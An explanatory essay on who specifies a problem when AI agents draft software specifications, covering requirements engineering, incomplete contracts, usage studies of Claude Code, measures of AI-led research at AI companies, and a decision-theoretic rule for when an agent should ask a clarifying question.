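# Who Specifies the Problem When an AI Writes the Specification

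## What a specification is and who used to write it

A specification is a written statement of what a piece of work must do and how to check that it does. Software engineers have argued for decades about how to write one, because the person who wants a program usually isn't the person who builds it, and the builder relies on the specification to know what is wanted. In the 2020s, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done a growing share of the building. More recently, people have also begun using these models before the building starts, to ask clarifying questions, draft the specification and propose a way to carry it out.

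A task starts with an intent, which is what a person wants the result to achieve, including what they haven't yet said or decided. The specification puts some of that intent into writing. A usable specification includes acceptance criteria, which are the conditions under which the person will accept the result. A plan then sets out the steps and methods for meeting the specification, somebody implements the plan, and the person accepts the result or sends it back.

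### One short request

A marketing manager might ask a colleague or a chatbot to "remove the duplicate customers from our mailing list". The request sounds complete. Suppose the list includes these three records.

| Record | Name | Email | Home address | Last order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maria Keller | maria@ | 12 Mill Lane | 2021 |
| B | M. Keller | maria@ | 40 Station Road | 2026 |
| C | Tom Keller | tom@ | 40 Station Road | 2024 |

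If duplicates are records that share an email address, A and B are duplicates and Tom is a separate customer. If duplicates are records from one household, B and C are duplicates and A looks like a separate customer. Both rules cut three records to two, so the manager could not tell from the count which rule the programmer had used. The right rule depends on why she asked. She needs the household rule if she is worried about postage on a printed catalogue, since one copy per household is enough, and the email rule if customers have complained about getting the same email twice.

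The request also leaves open which record to keep. B probably has the current address, but A may hold the customer number that the accounts department uses. "Remove" could mean deleting a record or only flagging it so that the next mailing skips it. Deleting is riskier, because a mistake may erase years of order history instead of just causing a customer to miss one catalogue.

This request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information a competent person would need to fulfil it. One remedy is to ask a clarifying question, such as "is this for post or for email?" After a few such questions, a specification might read: two records are duplicates when their email addresses match, ignoring capital letters; keep the one with the most recent order; flag the others as inactive and delete nothing. The acceptance criteria might be that no two active records share an email address, that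 every address on the old list is still on the new one, and that the table has as many rows as before. The plan would be to back up the table, group the records by email address, set the flags and print the changes for the manager to check.

The criterion about keeping every address is easy to forget, but without it a program that deactivates every record would pass the test for duplicates. *A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) sets two conditions on an ideal requirements document that cover mistakes of this kind. Every statement in the document should be valid for all acceptable products, and any product that satisfies every statement should be acceptable. These properties are usually called soundness and completeness. A sound specification does not reject correct results, and a complete one rejects incorrect results. Under the email rule, "no two active records share an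 email address" is sound but, on its own, badly incomplete. Adding "the list must shrink by a tenth" would make the specification unsound, since the list may not have that many duplicates.

### The world and the machine

A program can meet every line of its specification and still disappoint the person who asked for it. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, explained how, using the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. The computer that controls the turnstile can detect a coin in the slot and a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect anyone entering. To get from the zoo's wish to a program, the engineer needs facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the computer does: nobody can enter without first pushing, each push lets in one visitor, and nobody can push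 a locked barrier. Given those facts, the engineer can meet the zoo's requirement with a rule about only coins, pushes and locks. If the computer keeps the barrier locked unless coins outnumber pushes, entries will never outnumber payments.

In their terms the zoo's wish is the requirement, which concerns the world, and the rule about coins and locks is the specification, which concerns the machine at the point where it touches the world. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote the relation in one line:

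E, S ⊢ R

Here E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol in the middle, called a turnstile, means that R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the world.

In the mailing list example, R is "no customer gets the catalogue twice" and S is "no two active records share an email address". R follows from S only if E includes the claim that each customer has given the firm just one email address. That claim is false for a customer who signed up once with her work address and once with her home address, and she will get two catalogues even if the program has no bugs. The manager presumably also wants no customer to be dropped from the list. For that, E must include the claim that no two customers share an email address, but many couples share one.

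Jackson gives a far more serious example from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicator showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator depended only on whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that operated the valve. Nobody had written down what "shut" meant and how to recognise it, which Jackson thinks made the mistake easy. Ordinary words such as "flight", "customer" and "duplicate" cause the same problem. Jackson asks, for example, whether a cancelled flight is a flight, and whether two flights can combine into one.

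Zave and Jackson's best-known paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), turned these distinctions into general definitions. According to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course summary of the paper, a requirement expresses what the customer wants, whereas a specification must be directly implementable and help satisfy the requirements. Zave has described the paper's lesson about requirements as being that the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

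The scheme gives the customer two jobs. One is to supply facts, since the people who run the zoo or the mailing list are likely to know things about it that a programmer does not. The other is to determine the requirements, which Jackson and Zave call "the customer's prerogative." In their example, the customer decides whether the job is to control a turnstile or to make the zoo profitable and, if the goal is profit, whether the developers may recommend selling the zoo for its land. An engineer who knew every fact about the zoo would still have no authority to make these decisions.

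### Why the builder held the pen

Clients rarely arrive with R and E written out. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) called deciding precisely what to build the hardest part of building a software system, and the hardest to fix later. He wrote that clients do not know what they want and usually do not know which questions need answers, so the most important thing a builder does for them is to draw out the requirements over many rounds. He also argued that nobody can specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, so he recommended early prototypes.

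This was part of a larger argument about tools. Brooks split the work into an essential part, working out what the software should be, and an accidental part, expressing that in a form a machine can run. Better tools had mostly made the accidental part easier. Eliminating that part would make the work ten times as fast if it took nine tenths of the effort, but only twice as fast if it took half. Brooks believed the essential part already took most of the time, though he offered no measurement. He applied the same reasoning to the artificial intelligence of his day, writing that the hard thing is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He was also skeptical of mathematical proofs that a program is correct, because even a perfect proof shows only that the program meets its specification.

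Parnas and Clements agreed that users or their representatives should ideally write the requirements document, but observed that users are rarely equipped to do so. In practice, developers have long written the draft, and the users' representatives have reviewed and eventually approved it.

Like draft specifications, agreements between people have gaps, and economists and lawyers have a well-developed account of why. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that account to the goals that designers set for AI systems. Its example is a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People fail to think of every contingency, and thinking and drafting take effort. Some conditions are impossible to describe unambiguously or to verify afterwards.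 Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, as when the marketing manager wants to see how many households have two records before she decides how to handle them.

The pea contract still works because law and custom supply the missing terms. Sellers know without being told that rotten peas do not count. Programmers filled the gaps in their instructions in much the same way. A programmer down the corridor would know that the "mailing list" was the one for the Christmas catalogue and that the accounts department would be furious about deleted orders, or she could ask if she didn't know.

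The shared background was often missing. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, interviewed people on 17 large projects and traced problems with productivity and quality to thinly spread knowledge of the application, requirements that conflicted or kept changing, and breakdowns in communication. Parnas and Clements had wanted a requirements document partly to stop programmers, who often did not know the customer's business, from making the customer's decisions by accident.

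Three decades later, companies were still complaining about much the same problems. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) drew on a survey of 228 companies in 10 countries. Respondents most often cited incomplete or hidden requirements, poor communication with the customer and moving targets, and these were also the problems most related to project failure. The survey records practitioners' own accounts, so it is weak evidence about causes. *Supporting Requirements Engineering Research that Industry Needs* (2017), from the same survey programme, reports that many respondents were already using templates for writing requirements, so templates alone evidently do not solve the problem. Any fair test of a language model in this role has to compare it with this rather poor human record.

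### From finishing lines to writing the specification

Language models entered this arrangement at the lowest level, as coding assistants that completed lines. A programmer typed the start of a statement, the model suggested the rest, and the programmer accepted or ignored the suggestion. Somebody had already decided what counted as a duplicate customer, and the model helped put that decision into code, the part of the work Brooks called saying it.

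Agents, which came next, are language models that act through tools, for example by editing files and running programs, so a person can hand them a whole request. In the cycle that *Agentic Software* (2026) describes, a person states the intent and constraints, the agent plans, executes, validates and delivers, and the person audits the outcome. The unit of work is therefore larger. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives "add rate limiting to the orders API" (cap how often other programs may call the ordering system) as a typical task, and leaves intent, oversight and strategy to people.

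An agent given a whole request must also fill in what the request leaves out. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, imagines a developer who types "Add photo sharing to my app". The prompt doesn't specify the file formats, the size limit, who may see the pictures or where the app stores them, so the agent will return plausible code that rests on dozens of assumptions, many of them wrong.

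Programmers always made assumptions too, but writing in a programming language forced them to notice some. To write a line that compares two customer records, a programmer has to choose which fields to compare. When an agent writes that line, the agent makes that choice, and the manager who typed the request never sees it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) warns that an agent's ability to adapt to loose language can conceal unresolved issues. It proposes moving gradually from natural language, through clarification and structured text, towards a formal specification, which is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check work against it.

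Most recently, agents have begun writing the specifications that they or other agents then follow. Piskala describes methods in which a model drafts a specification from a short prompt and people refine it before any coding starts. Several commercial tools for spec-driven development now work similarly. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes the process in more detail for a system that builds operating systems with agents. A specification agent reads the developer's request and the existing code, looking for the parts the change would affect and for missing or conflicting information. It then "grills" the developer with focused questions. After each answer, it analyzes the code again, which may raise more questions, and it repeats this until it and the developer share an interpretation of the task. The agent then writes both the plan and the specification.

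*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar system called Yuma, whose requirements agent asks about goals, functions, technologies and constraints before it writes a detailed specification. According to the survey, Yuma's evaluation does not establish how well the resulting requirements cover what people need.

This is nominally the 1986 arrangement, in which the builder drafts the specification and the customer approves it. Brooks's argument fits it less well, because he expected tools to help people express decisions rather than help make them, and an agent that interviews the client has started to help make them. The agent also lacks much of what the colleague down the corridor knew. It can read the customer table and find every shared email address. But unless someone has told it that the list is for a printed catalogue, it may sensibly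 ask which record to keep and never ask about households.

According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, accountability in agentic development is judged against the specification. If the marketing manager complains in January that half the couples in town received two catalogues, the agent's work may match the specification perfectly, and she approved that specification. She contributed an eight-word request, answers to some questions that the model chose, and a yes at the end. The model wrote the document that defines success, so it is unclear how much she specified. Brooks thought that clients usually do not know which questions need answers. If he was right, the model did a large part of deciding what to build when it chose the questions.

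## Deciding which decisions to hand over

The marketing manager's eight words left dozens of choices open, and she would not want to make all of them herself. She has no opinion on how the program sorts the records before comparing them, but she would have a strong one on sending two catalogues to every couple in town, if she knew the question had come up. An agent would save her no time if it asked about every choice, but if it never asked, it would decide how many catalogues each couple gets as casually as it decides how to sort the records.

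A person might keep a decision for any of three reasons. She may have information that the model lacks. She may have authority, because the choice is hers to make or because she will have to answer for it. Or she may be more competent than the model at judging that sort of question. The same person often has all three, so people rarely need to separate them in ordinary work. With models, it matters which reason applies, because a better model removes only some of them.

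### What only the person knows

The manager knows that the list is for a printed catalogue. If this knowledge is the only reason to involve her, a resourceful agent might not need to. It could find a printer's invoice in a shared folder, see that last year's mailing went out in early December, and conclude that she wants one copy per household. Colleagues often make inferences like this, and nobody thinks they are overstepping.

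How far a model can get this way depends on its access as well as its ability. An agent that can't open the shared folder won't find the invoice, and people leave much of what they know about their work unwritten. The agent may also have no sign that it guessed wrong, because the finished list looks equally plausible under either rule for duplicates.

The manager hasn't formed some of her preferences yet. If she is waiting for the household count before she decides, the agent can't learn what she wants by reading more. A model could still predict what she would decide once she saw the count, and the prediction might be good. But acting on it would mean making the decision in her place, and more information can't settle whether the agent may do that.

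### What is the person's to decide

A model that perfectly predicted the choices of the zoo's owners would have no more right to choose the zoo's goals than Jackson and Zave's engineer does. The owners have to live with the consequences if the choice turns out badly, and they must answer to others for it.

The person who typed the request doesn't always have the authority to decide. If the agent asks the marketing manager whether it may delete old customer records, she may well say yes, although the order history belongs to the accounts department. She isn't entitled to make that decision, so inferring her wishes more accurately would not help.

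The usual objection is that people delegate authority every day. The manager can tell the agent to use its own judgement about which record to keep, and the choice is then the agent's. People seem willing to do this. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research into real use of Claude, Anthropic's model. In more than half of the roughly 250,000 conversations studied, people delegated consequential tasks. This counts against the idea that people keep the important work for themselves.

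Handing over a consequential task doesn't always mean handing over the consequential decisions in it. Someone can delegate a large job and keep the two or three choices that matter, or delegate a small one and lose those choices without noticing. The manager can delegate only what she has authority over, and she can hardly delegate a choice that she doesn't know exists. She didn't know that there was both an email rule and a household rule, so her request did not authorise the agent to choose between them.

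The manager also remains responsible for the outcome of a choice she delegates. If the Christmas mailing goes wrong, she will have to explain it to her director, whatever the agent decided. Better models therefore do not directly weaken this reason. They make it reasonable to delegate more, but the manager still has to choose to delegate and can take the decision back.

### What the person judges better

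Of the reasons for a person to keep a decision, being better at it than the model is the most likely to weaken as models improve. An experienced programmer building a mailing list may know that customers mistype their own email addresses, and may therefore compare names as well. If the programmer keeps that decision only because the model would do it worse, then once the model does it better, insisting on a human choice makes the mailing list worse.

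Gaps of this kind can close quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude with human researchers at picking the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article describes the score both as picking a better step than the researcher and as matching the researcher's judgement. These are different achievements, so it is easier to trust the size of the gain than to say exactly what it means.

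Calling one decision better than another also requires a standard. The programmer can test which way of matching addresses catches more real duplicates, but no test can settle whether the firm should save postage or avoid the risk of leaving out a loyal customer, because that depends on what the firm cares about. Part of what looks like a manager's good judgement is the right to set the standard others judge by.

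Suppose the agent could read every file in the firm and judged as well as the best programmer the manager has ever worked with. She would still want it to consult her on anything she has to answer for or hasn't yet made up her mind about. She would want it to ask before deleting anything, and she would want to see the number of shared households before settling on a rule. She probably wouldn't want it to ask whether to ignore capital letters in email addresses.

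### How people and Claude Code divide the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measures how people split decisions with an agent in practice. It covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, a language model read the transcripts and the researchers worked with its classifications.

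The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning and execution. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. The model then credited each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session and about 20% of the execution decisions.

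Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That is a fair summary of the averages, but the line between planning and execution is less firm than it sounds. In the mailing list example, treating records from one household as duplicates is a planning decision if somebody says so before the agent writes the code. If nobody does, the same decision appears only as a line of code that compares the address field, and it might count as execution or might never reach the list of meaningful decisions at all. The users' 70% is a share of the planning visible in the transcript, and their share of everything that shaped the result could be lower.

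Claude made the other 30% of the planning decisions, which by the study's definition can include what counts as done. The average doesn't show whether those decisions were trivial or whether some users let the agent write its own acceptance criteria.

The researchers also counted Claude's actions, such as reading a file or running a command, between one user message and the next. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. When users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. So when users hand over the planning, about twice as much happens before they next look at the work. This doesn't show that handing over the planning causes the difference, because people may leave the planning to Claude mainly on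 jobs that need little watching.

The second half of the study looks at users' expertise, which the model rated on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. It applies to the task and has little to do with job titles. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules the script must enforce and spots the case it gets wrong.

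The main measure was "verified success", which a session met only if the model both judged that the user had achieved their aim and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved changes that matched the work. Many sessions that went well will have left no such evidence, so the low percentages below do not mean that most of the work failed.

| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
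| Claude's actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 (experts) |
| Claude's output per prompt | about 600 words | about 3,200 words (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

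The researchers adjusted the success rates by comparing sessions that involved the same kind of work, of about the same estimated value, on the same subject and in the same month, by people in the same broad group of occupations. Most of the gain in success came between novice and intermediate, and deep expertise added only a little more.

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations did only slightly better than everyone else. They reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for others, and at least partial success 89% of the time, compared with 88%. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers, though Anthropic notes that managers may just be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they asked for.

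These results suggest that knowing the problem matters more than knowing how to code, but they don't separate information from competence. The accountant's reconciliation rules are information, which Claude could have used just as well if it had found them in a manual, while spotting the case that the script mishandles is competence. The expertise rating combines the two, so it can't show how much of the experts' advantage a better model would remove. Anthropic proposes tracking whether the benefit of expertise shrinks over time, which would suggest that models are beginning to supply the judgement that users now bring.

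The numbers warrant caution because they come from one vendor studying its own product and cover only interactive use. The company acknowledges that the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. Leaving it out probably overstates the human share of planning, since people who hand over a whole job without supervising it are more likely to be in the excluded group.

The classifications also come from a model reading transcripts. Anthropic checked them against automatic records of each session and against a stronger model, which agreed on most sessions, but it had no reliable human labels. The expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript, so a session in which Claude keeps having to correct the user will look both inexpert and unsuccessful. The method may therefore account for some of the link between the ratings. The researchers also could not see what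 happened afterwards, such as whether anyone used the code. A programmer could commit the household rule to the mailing system with every test passing, and this would count as a verified success even if the complaint about the list had been about duplicate emails.

### Who chooses the problem in AI research

People who request software usually say what problem it should solve. In research, finding a problem worth working on is a large part of the job, so research is a better place to check whether models are taking over the choice of goals. AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own laboratories, but the headline numbers are easy to misread.

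In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by the research organisation Epoch AI, which divided a frontier laboratory's work into more than sixty tasks and graded how far AI had automated each on a scale from 0 to 5. At grade 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At grade 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At grade 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

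Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from July staff records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 types. Claude investigated how people and models carried out each type, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. More than 90% of the work reached "collaborates" or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

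By Epoch AI's definition, a model that leads a task starts from somebody else's request. It chooses the execution and probably most of the method, while a person chooses the goal and accepts the result. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry behind the measure as a shift to AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The 26% figure isn't enough to confirm that this has happened, but we can't quite rule it out either, because some tasks in a laboratory consist of deciding what to work on. If Claude led one of those, it would have drafted the priorities and a person would have approved them, the same arrangement the marketing manager had with her specification.

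OpenAI has been more explicit about who sets the direction. Its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) states that people still choose what the research should focus on and which findings to follow up, and that they still make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deploying systems. The company sorted its coding agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating). Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text the agents produced.

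Volume of text is a poor measure of planning, however. An agent may write thousands of lines of code to carry out a one-sentence decision, so planning would make up little of the agents' output even in a laboratory where they made many of the decisions. The figures on supervision are more informative. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. People can only intervene so often. By mid-August the research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for each human workday, so each researcher had to direct several times as much work as one person could do.

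OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where agents succeed on their own. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Researchers had set the goals before handing over these tasks, so the success rates concern execution and whatever smaller choices it involved. Anyone dividing up work by competence would need more than a single rule for "research tasks", because the model may be the better judge of whether a training run is healthy but a poor judge of how to write inference code.

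Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had privileged access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw the redacted material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

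### Choosing the experiments for a given problem

A benchmark can separate choices that company statistics combine. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it measures only the design and interpretation. Jaffe and Sherburn set the goals by writing eight AI research problems, each with a fixed score to improve. The model under test proposed experiments in words. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back, and the first model then decided what to try next. The tested model therefore did none of the execution, whereas execution was the agent's main contribution in Claude Code.

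For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding model and had the same budget, 40 hours on one H100, a chip used for training AI. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The benchmark took the best human attempt on each problem as its standard and computed a ratio:

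multiplier = (computing time the expert needed to reach score *s*) ÷ (computing time the model needed to reach score *s*)

Here *s* is the worse of the two final scores. If the expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems, but even its lower end is above the experts' level.

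Competence is no longer a general reason to have a person choose the experiments for a well-defined problem. Using Opus 5.5 was also cheaper, at an average of $282 per run compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a laboratory would be tempted to hand over the choice even if the model were only about as good as the expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn found a weakness in how models interpret results. In the strongest human runs, people began by measuring how much a score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. A person who left the choice of experiments to a model could still help by asking whether an apparent gain was real.

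The experts had no such edge in originality. In 540 of the models' final submissions, and in all of the experts', every component already existed in the research literature. The experts modified existing components in only 8% of their submissions. The problems rewarded skilled combination of known methods within a short budget, so the results are weak evidence of who would do better on a question that needed a new idea.

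A smaller experiment gives the most useful result for dividing decisions. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the model that a hidden score existed but not how they computed it, and took away the data it would have used to check its progress, so it had to guess what its client wanted. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model, Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with the human experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts had the scoring method.

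Both models lost about half their efficiency or more when they weren't told the goal, although Opus 5.0 was far stronger than the other model. It was better at improvising a substitute measure, often by finding public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, but its proportional loss was similar. If that pattern held up on more problems, it would mean that better models get more done without being told what counts as success, but still benefit proportionally about as much from being told.

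None of this tests whether a model can pick the problem. Kanke (2026) went further in *rTaste*, giving six models seven recent papers on language processing and asking for new research inspired by each, with no suggested question. The models chose what to test, although a person had chosen the papers. They proposed small experiments, predicted the results and ranked the proposals. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank.

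Most of the choices were cautious. The reviewers classified 66% of the experiments as building on the paper, 24% as checking one of its claims and 5% as opening a direction that the paper had only suggested. Of the 415 experiments, the study rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those as both going beyond the paper and not obvious. The models were less good at picking the best of their ideas. Their top choice matched the most valued experiment more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it beat taking the experiment the model had written down first.

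The judges in that study were also language models, and the study compared the models' rankings with random and first-written picks, not with a human researcher's. It is therefore evidence that the models select poorly among their own ideas, but not that people select better. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment that found no sign that any of the four frontier AI companies it covered had handed research agendas or budgets over to agents.

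A model that ranked ideas very well would remove one reason for that caution. But an agenda also commits a company's money and determines what kind of AI it builds, and somebody has to answer for both. The largest such choice is whether to pursue AI that improves itself. OpenAI wrote in September that this decision must depend partly on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". By that standard, some of the authority lies outside the company, so its researchers could not delegate that part to a model.

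## Deciding whether the model should ask or assume

An agent that recognises that a decision belongs to the marketing manager still has to choose between interrupting her and guessing her answer. Either can waste her time. Under a simple rule from decision theory, the agent should ask when the expected loss from acting on a guess is greater than the expected loss from acting on her answer plus the loss from interrupting her.

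Suppose the agent has read the request and the customer table, and puts the chance that she means "same email" at 70% and "same household" at 30%. She loses 120 minutes if the agent guesses wrong and 5 minutes if it asks. If the agent acts without asking, it should use the email rule, which will be wrong 30% of the time, for an average loss of 36 minutes. If it asks and her answer is always right, she loses only the 5 minutes. If her answer is wrong one time in ten, she loses an average of 17 minutes (5 plus a tenth of 120), which is still less than half the average loss from guessing.

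Write *p* for the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *e* for the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* for the cost of a mistake and *c* for the cost of the question. The agent should ask when

pL > c + eL, or equivalently p > e + c/L

If the answer is always correct, the threshold is 5/120, or about 4%, so an agent that is 95% sure of the email rule should still ask. If answers are wrong one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 14%.

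A question is worthless if no answer would change what the agent does. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the manager needs the email rule. It asks her, and she replies "household", but she gets one answer in ten wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she needs the household rule is now about 32%. An agent that treated her reply purely as evidence would still use the email rule, so it had no reason to ask.

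The agent can also look for the answer itself. If a printer's invoice in the shared folder made the household rule 97% likely, acting on that rule would lose 3.6 minutes on average, less than asking a question would.

### Deleting, flagging and stating the assumption

The threshold depends heavily on how long a mistake would take to fix. Suppose the agent would delete the duplicates without a backup, and rebuilding the lost order histories would take 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. The threshold with a reliable answer then falls to about one in 1,200. An agent that is 99% sure should still ask, because acting without asking would lose an hour on average.

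Deleting the records is still risky after asking. If the manager's answer is wrong one time in ten, acting on it has an expected loss of 605 minutes. Making a backup, or flagging the records without deleting them, protects her better because it makes a mistake quick to fix, whereas asking only makes one slightly less likely.

If the work is reversible, the agent can instead flag duplicates using the email rule and put a note at the top of its reply: "I treated records with the same email address as duplicates, so 412 households will still get more than one copy." Suppose the manager needs one minute to read the note and, if the rule is wrong, ten minutes to have the agent switch rules.

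| What the agent does | Expected loss in minutes |
|---|---|
| Guesses and doesn't mention it | 30% × 120 = 36 |
| Asks, and the answer is always right | 5 |
| Asks, and the answer is wrong one time in ten | 5 + 10% × 120 = 17 |
| Flags the records and states its assumption, and she always reads the note | 1 + 30% × 10 = 4 |
| Does the same, but she misses the note half the time | 1 + 30% × (½ × 10 + ½ × 120) = 20.5 |

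Stating the assumption is slightly better than asking, even if her answer would be reliable, but only if she reads the note. If she misses it more than about 3% of the time, asking is better. An assumption stated in the ninth paragraph of a summary is therefore not much better than a silent guess. She also has to read the note before the catalogues go to the printer, because switching rules after that is expensive.

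Stating the assumption helps more when the person is away. A question asked at eleven at night may hold up an agent until morning, even if the manager needs only five minutes to answer it. Some products now let the user correct a model while it works. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show its plan at the start so the user can redirect it partway through.

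### Why the agent should be unsure of the goal

This arithmetic applies only if the agent is uncertain what the manager wants. A machine with a fixed objective has no reason to ask what its objective should be, even if its designer chose it badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) proposed a different arrangement, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible goals and updates them as it watches what the person does. Information about the goal can help the robot earn more reward, so asking a question is another action with benefits and drawbacks. For a single question, the best policy in such a game is the rule above.

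The person in the game can also do better by considering how the robot will interpret her choice than by simply making what she likes best. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Two staples are her best choice on their own, worth 1.02, but the robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

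The manager faces the same problem when she answers a question. If she replies "email", the agent may keep both records of a customer who signed up with two addresses. "Email, but merge anyone who is obviously the same person" would be a better answer, though she will think of it only if she can guess how the agent would interpret "email".

She can't avoid the exchange by writing everything down at the start, for the same reasons that left gaps in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's pea contract. Economists who study such incomplete contracts therefore ask how a contract can deal with events it doesn't mention. It can, for example, name who decides. An instruction such as "ask me before you drop anyone who ordered this year" doesn't describe the cases that might come up, but it leaves those decisions to her. Economists call this authority a residual control right.

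Law and custom fill many of the remaining gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a robot whose designer rewards it for carrying boxes across a room but hasn't thought about a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over. A human worker would walk round it, even though their employment contract probably doesn't mention vases either. They conclude that AI systems need to learn to fill gaps from shared norms, as people do.

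This helps separate the questions the agent should ask from those it shouldn't. It shouldn't ask whether to preserve the accounts department's records, just as the worker shouldn't ask about the vase. But no custom determines whether a firm sends a married couple one catalogue or two, so the agent has reason to ask.

### Estimating what a question will reveal

To apply the rule, an agent has to estimate how much it would learn from a question before asking it. This expected information gain is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty that remains after the answer. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants one way of handling duplicates and a 30% chance that they want another, its uncertainty is about 0.88 bits, and a reliable answer removes all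 of it. The calculation is easy to do by hand for two options, but an open-ended request has far too many possible goals and replies for that.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to choose questions without doing the full calculation. During training they had a written statement of what the user really wanted. They measured how probable the model found that statement before the exchange and again after the question and answer, and rewarded the model for the increase:

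reward = (log probability of the true goal after the exchange − log probability before) ÷ length of the goal

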